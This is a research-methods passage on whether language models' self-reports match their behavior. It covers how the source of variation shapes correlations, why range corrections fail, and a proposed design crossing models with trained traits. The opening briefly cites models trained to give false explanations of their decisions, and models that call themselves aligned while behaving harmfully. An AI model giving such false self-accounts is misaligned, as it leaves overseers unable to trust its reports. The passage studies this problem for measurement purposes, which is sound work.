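Other methods separate self-reports from behavior more cleanly. Zhong and colleagues trained small Gemma models to give false explanations of their decisions while still following the same rules. Steering may also work, since *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports nearly perpendicular directions for changing self-reports and behavior. Training can also improve one kind of self-report without another. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models from four families to predict their own answers to single prompts, the models got better at this but no better at describing their general tendencies.

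The most useful trained variants for a validity study would include some in which only the self-description changed and some in which only the behavior changed. For example, a probe meant to measure harmful behavior should give high scores to the legal-data models even though they describe themselves as aligned. On the finance-trained models, a probe that only detects how a model describes itself would perform just as well.

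## The same two measures under each source of variation

Suppose a researcher gives the same questionnaire and the same behavioral test to every subject, and changes only the source of variation. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Both measures respond equally to the trait (a = b = 1), and each has an error variance of 1.

| What differs across subjects | Where this might happen | Calculation | r |
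|---|---|---|---|
| The trait, with variance 0.25 | A few similar models | 0.25 / 1.25 | .20 |
| The same trait variance, plus a shared cause with variance 0.5 that raises both measures | Models that differ in post-training | 0.75 / 1.75 | .43 |
| The same trait variance, plus a persona effect with variance 4 on self-report only | Personas, with a task their wording can't affect | 0.25 / √(5.25 × 1.25) | .10 |
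| The same trait variance, plus a persona effect with variance 4 on both measures | Personas, with posts written in character | 4.25 / 5.25 | .81 |
| The trait, with variance 4 | Strong steering or training | 4 / 5 | .80 |

The instruments are identical throughout, but r ranges from .10 to .81.

Similar correlations can also have very different causes. Under strong steering or training, all of the covariance comes from the trait. When a persona affects both measures, 94% of the covariance (4/4.25) comes from the persona's wording, yet r is almost the same. The .80 is optimistic, because it is calculated as if steering or training changed nothing except the trait.

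Averaging 25 answers on each measure would hide most of these differences. The correlation of .10 would rise only to .22, but all the others would rise above .85.

### Why the range correction doesn't help

Psychologists often correct correlations for differences in range, so it might seem possible to convert all five values to a common scale. The correction was designed for selection. If a university has 500 applicants and admits the 200 with the best test scores, it knows the later grades of only those 200. Their test scores vary less than those of all the applicants, which lowers the correlation between scores and grades. Pfaffel, Schober and Spiel (2016), in *A Comparison of Three Approaches to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range*, give the usual formula for estimating the correlation among all applicants:

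corrected r = r(S/s) / √(1 + r²(S²/s² − 1))

where s is the standard deviation of the test scores among the admitted students and S is the standard deviation among all applicants.

Now suppose a researcher finds a correlation of .20 across a few similar models and uses this formula to predict the correlation under strong steering. The variance of the self-reports rises from 1.25 to 5, so S/s is 2, and the formula gives

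0.40 / √1.12 = .38

The actual correlation is .80. In the other direction, the formula turns .80 into .55 instead of .20.

The formula fails because it assumes that someone selected the subjects by their observed scores. As Mendoza, Bard and colleagues (2004) explain in *Criterion-Related Validity in Multiple-Hurdle Designs*, the formula requires the same regression line and the same error variance in both groups. The slope for predicting behavior from self-report is the covariance divided by the variance of the self-reports, which is 0.25/1.25 = .20 across the similar models and 4/5 = .80 under steering. Under steering, a one-point difference in self-report predicts four times as large a difference in behavior, because more of the self-report difference comes from the trait.

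Selecting answers by their self-ratings would not change the slope. If the researcher kept only steered answers with self-ratings in a narrow band, reducing the variance of the self-ratings from 5 to 1.25, the slope would still be .80 and the correlation would be .55, as the formula predicts. The trait variance would still be 1.6, because answers with the same self-rating can differ in the trait. Across the similar models, the self-reports also have a variance of 1.25, but the trait variance is only 0.25.

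No formula based only on the original correlation and the spread of the self-reports could work. The self-reports have a variance of 5.25 in both persona cases, so any such formula must predict the same correlation for both. This one predicts .39, but the actual correlations are .10 and .81.

This also affects comparisons with people. Under the range correction, simulated people's questionnaire scores would need 2.2 times the spread of real people's to explain why Serapio-García and colleagues found a higher correlation for simulated people. But if the extra spread came entirely from the trait, and the two measures were equally noisy, 1.4 times would be enough.

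Selecting on behavior causes a different problem. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) shows that keeping only cases with high scores on the outcome changes the regression slope as well as the correlation. Researchers do this when they discard trained variants that don't show the intended behavior. In *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, Gross and Fleischman consider the most realistic case to be one where the assumptions about the regression and the selection both fail.

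The correction does have a legitimate use with language models. Suppose a researcher gives a cheap questionnaire to 200 models and an expensive behavioral test to the 25 with the highest scores. As in university admissions, the correction could estimate the correlation across all 200 if the relationship is linear and the errors are equally large at every questionnaire score.

### Correcting for a known intervention

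Another version of the correction handles selection on a third variable, Z, if researchers know how much Z varies in both groups. Steering strength could serve as Z. In ordinary use the strength is always zero, so it doesn't vary, and the formula reduces to the *partial correlation*, which is the correlation between two measures with Z held constant:

(r between X and Y − r between Z and X × r between Z and Y) / √((1 − r² between Z and X)(1 − r² between Z and Y))

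Suppose steering adds 3.75 to a natural trait variance of 0.25. The strength then correlates √(3.75/5) = .866 with each measure, and the partial correlation is

(.80 − .75) / (1 − .75) = .20

This is the correlation without steering, so a researcher who has recorded the steering strength can recover that correlation. But the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the observed correlation, and a value of .82 instead of .80 would give .28 instead of .20. The method also assumes that each unit of strength has the same effect, an assumption that fails when strong steering damages the text.

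Even a precise partial correlation would describe how well the two measures agree across one model's answers at a fixed steering strength. It couldn't show how well they agree across different models, because nobody has a measure, comparable to steering strength, of how thoroughly each developer trained its assistant.

A more useful common scale is the effect of each change in its own units. If one step of steering raises a self-rating by 0.5 points and a gift by $8, and the effects are linear, testing seven strengths instead of three changes the correlation but not those two slopes.

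### What each source is good for

The published cases suggest the following comparison, though its estimates of trait variance are rough because no study measured the trait separately from all its instruments.

| Source | One subject | Likely trait variance | Typical shared cause | Measures it can distort | What the correlation generalizes to | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | A model | Often small | Broad assistant training; a habit of agreeing | Self-report, judges' ratings, choices between labeled options | Other models, if the sample has enough unrelated ones | Low per model, but few models exist |
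| Random settings | One combination of settings | Close to zero | A questionnaire left in the conversation | Self-report and behavior | The same model under similar settings | Low |
| Persona prompts | A persona | Large if the prompt names the trait, otherwise uncertain | The wording of the description | All three | Similar personas played by the same model | Low |
| Activation steering | A steering strength | Large, and set by the researcher | Damaged text; a general change in style | All three, and the probe by arithmetic | The same model under similar steering | Moderate; requires access to activations |
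| Conversation | A turn | Small | Drift; how well the conversation is going | Self-report and probe | Similar conversations with the same model | Moderate if the study uses a probe |
| Installed traits | A trained variant | Large, and set by the researcher | Learned self-descriptions; lost abilities | All three | Variants trained in a similar way | High |
| Training stages | A release before or after post-training | Moderate to large | Everything else that post-training changes | All three | Other releases with similar training | Low if the developer released both |

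Steering and training produce the widest range of a trait, but the resulting correlation describes steered or trained models, while people usually want to know about ordinary ones.

Changing the source of variation doesn't guarantee more of it. In Kocielnik and colleagues' card game, played in a separate conversation from the questionnaire, differences between the eleven models accounted for about 80% of the variance in the number of cards turned over. The 30 personas and random noise together accounted for the rest. Risk-taking therefore varied more between models than between personas, even though the personas were designed to be diverse.

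Collecting more ratings of behavior would be fairly inexpensive. Contreras paid his raters $2.50 per session. If each of the 151 raters did one session, all 906 ratings cost about $380 before platform fees. Four times as many ratings would cost about $1,500 and would raise the reliability of the verbosity ratings from .31 to about .64, and the highest correlation a perfect questionnaire could reach from .56 to .80. He would not need new answers, because people had rated only 300 of the 2,500 he had. More models would be harder to get, because no budget would provide hundreds of unrelated developers.

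### Crossing models with assigned traits

The best design combines sources of variation so that each makes up for a weakness of another. It uses several models, sets each model to several levels of the trait, and also varies a second trait that should be unrelated to the first. Kocielnik and colleagues' study is the closest published example, but it varied settings and personas rather than assigned levels of a trait.

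Here is a version for caution, with generosity as the unrelated trait:

1. Choose eight open models from eight developers. Open models are necessary for the probe. Closed models could still take the questionnaire many times, since Contreras found that averages over 30 runs almost exactly matched scores computed from answer probabilities (r = .999 in the seven models that provided them).
2. Cross five levels of caution with two levels of generosity, which makes ten combinations.
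3. Train a separate copy of each model for each combination, always from the original model. Use new examples and a new random seed each time. The examples should show choices and avoid the words used in the questionnaire and in the texts for building the probe.
4. Add two controls for each model, the unaltered original and a copy trained on neutral examples. That brings the total to twelve conditions.
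5. Check that the training worked, using new choices like those in the training examples but none from the behavioral test.
6. Measure both traits in every condition by self-report, behavior and a probe. Give the questionnaire and the behavioral test in separate conversations, and don't tell the raters which condition they are rating.

The neutral copy shows the effect of the training procedure alone. If neutral training makes a model rate itself as more cautious, some of the change in the other copies probably wasn't caused by the cautious examples. The equivalent control for steering is a random direction of the same size, and for personas it is a description unrelated to either trait.

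Two levels of generosity are necessary because even a measure that never changes would pass the discriminant check. If generosity training moves the generosity measures and caution training doesn't, the researcher has good evidence that the measures can distinguish the two traits. But if each step of caution training raises self-rated caution by 0.8 points and self-rated generosity by 0.6, most of the change in self-rated caution may be a general change in how the model describes itself.

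Such overlap seems likely. In Kocielnik and colleagues' data, a model's attitude toward a behavior correlated about .6 to .8 with its intention to do it, compared with .49 in people. Wording each item in two opposed ways probably inflated the correlations for models, but scales that are distinct in people may still be strongly correlated in models.

Lin recommends crossing the change of interest with irrelevant ones, such as a change in prompt format. In this design, half of each copy's questionnaire runs could list the rating scale in reverse order. If the effect of caution training depended on the order, the questionnaire would be measuring something besides caution.

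Lin also suggests repeating a test until the score is precise enough, for example until its 95% interval is ±0.2 points on a five-point scale. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, that takes about 24 runs, and the researcher averages them into one score per condition.

### What 96 data points can show

Eight models in twelve conditions give 96 data points, but pooling them in one correlation would be a mistake. An r of .50 would have an interval of .33 to .64 if the points were independent, which they aren't. The correlation would also mix differences between developers with the effects of training.

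The researcher uses the 80 copies with assigned traits to answer the within-model question. For each model, the researcher computes a slope for predicting behavior from self-rated caution across its ten copies. Suppose the slopes, in points of behavior per point of self-rating, are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1, 0.0 and −0.3, with an average of 0.45. Treating each model as one observation gives a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.83, so the relationship is probably positive on average in models like these.

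But a user of a ninth model needs a wider interval, because that model may differ from the average:

0.45 ± 2.36 × 0.45 × √(1 + 1/8)

where the second 0.45 is the standard deviation of the eight slopes. The result runs from −0.68 to 1.58. Self-reports predict behavior well in five of the eight models, but this study can't tell the user whether the ninth will be one of those. Reporting only the average would hide this.

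The researcher should also report how much each measure changes per level of assigned caution. Suppose each level raises cautious behavior by 1 point in two models, but raises self-rated caution by 1 point in one and 0.2 in the other. The slopes for predicting behavior from self-report would be 1 and 5, although the training changed both models' behavior equally. The difference would come entirely from how the models answer the questionnaire.

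With eight language models, these simple summaries are probably better than a complicated statistical model. Lin suggests about 20 language models for stable estimates in a multilevel analysis, and considers results from fewer than five essentially descriptive. When every language model has the same number of conditions, averaging within each one first loses little information. The researcher should choose the main comparison in advance, since two traits and three kinds of measure already give 15 correlations within each language model.

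The same 80 copies also allow a test of whether the two measures correlate across differences that nobody assigned. Within each model, removing the average effects of caution and generosity leaves four independent differences among the ten copies, or 32 across the eight models. The correlation between the remaining variation in self-reports and in behavior would have to reach about .34 to be significant.

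The eight unaltered models are too few to estimate the between-model correlation precisely. A correlation of .50 across them would have a 95% confidence interval of −.32 to .89, and only correlations above about .71 would be significant. Adding 39 unaltered models would help more than adding trained copies, which wouldn't improve the estimate at all. With 47 unrelated models, there would be an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .40, and the new models would need no training.

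The remaining eight data points, from the neutral copies, are only a check on the training. A small effect in them would be reassuring but wouldn't rule out a shared cause that appears only in caution training, such as a learned self-description.

Repeating the design with steering instead of training would help with this problem. Steering doesn't teach the model anything, so a learned self-description couldn't explain the agreement. Steering does add a vector to the activations that the probe reads, but training avoids this. If the two methods gave similar slopes in the same model, a single artifact would be a less likely explanation. If the slopes differed, at least one of them would depend on how the trait was changed.
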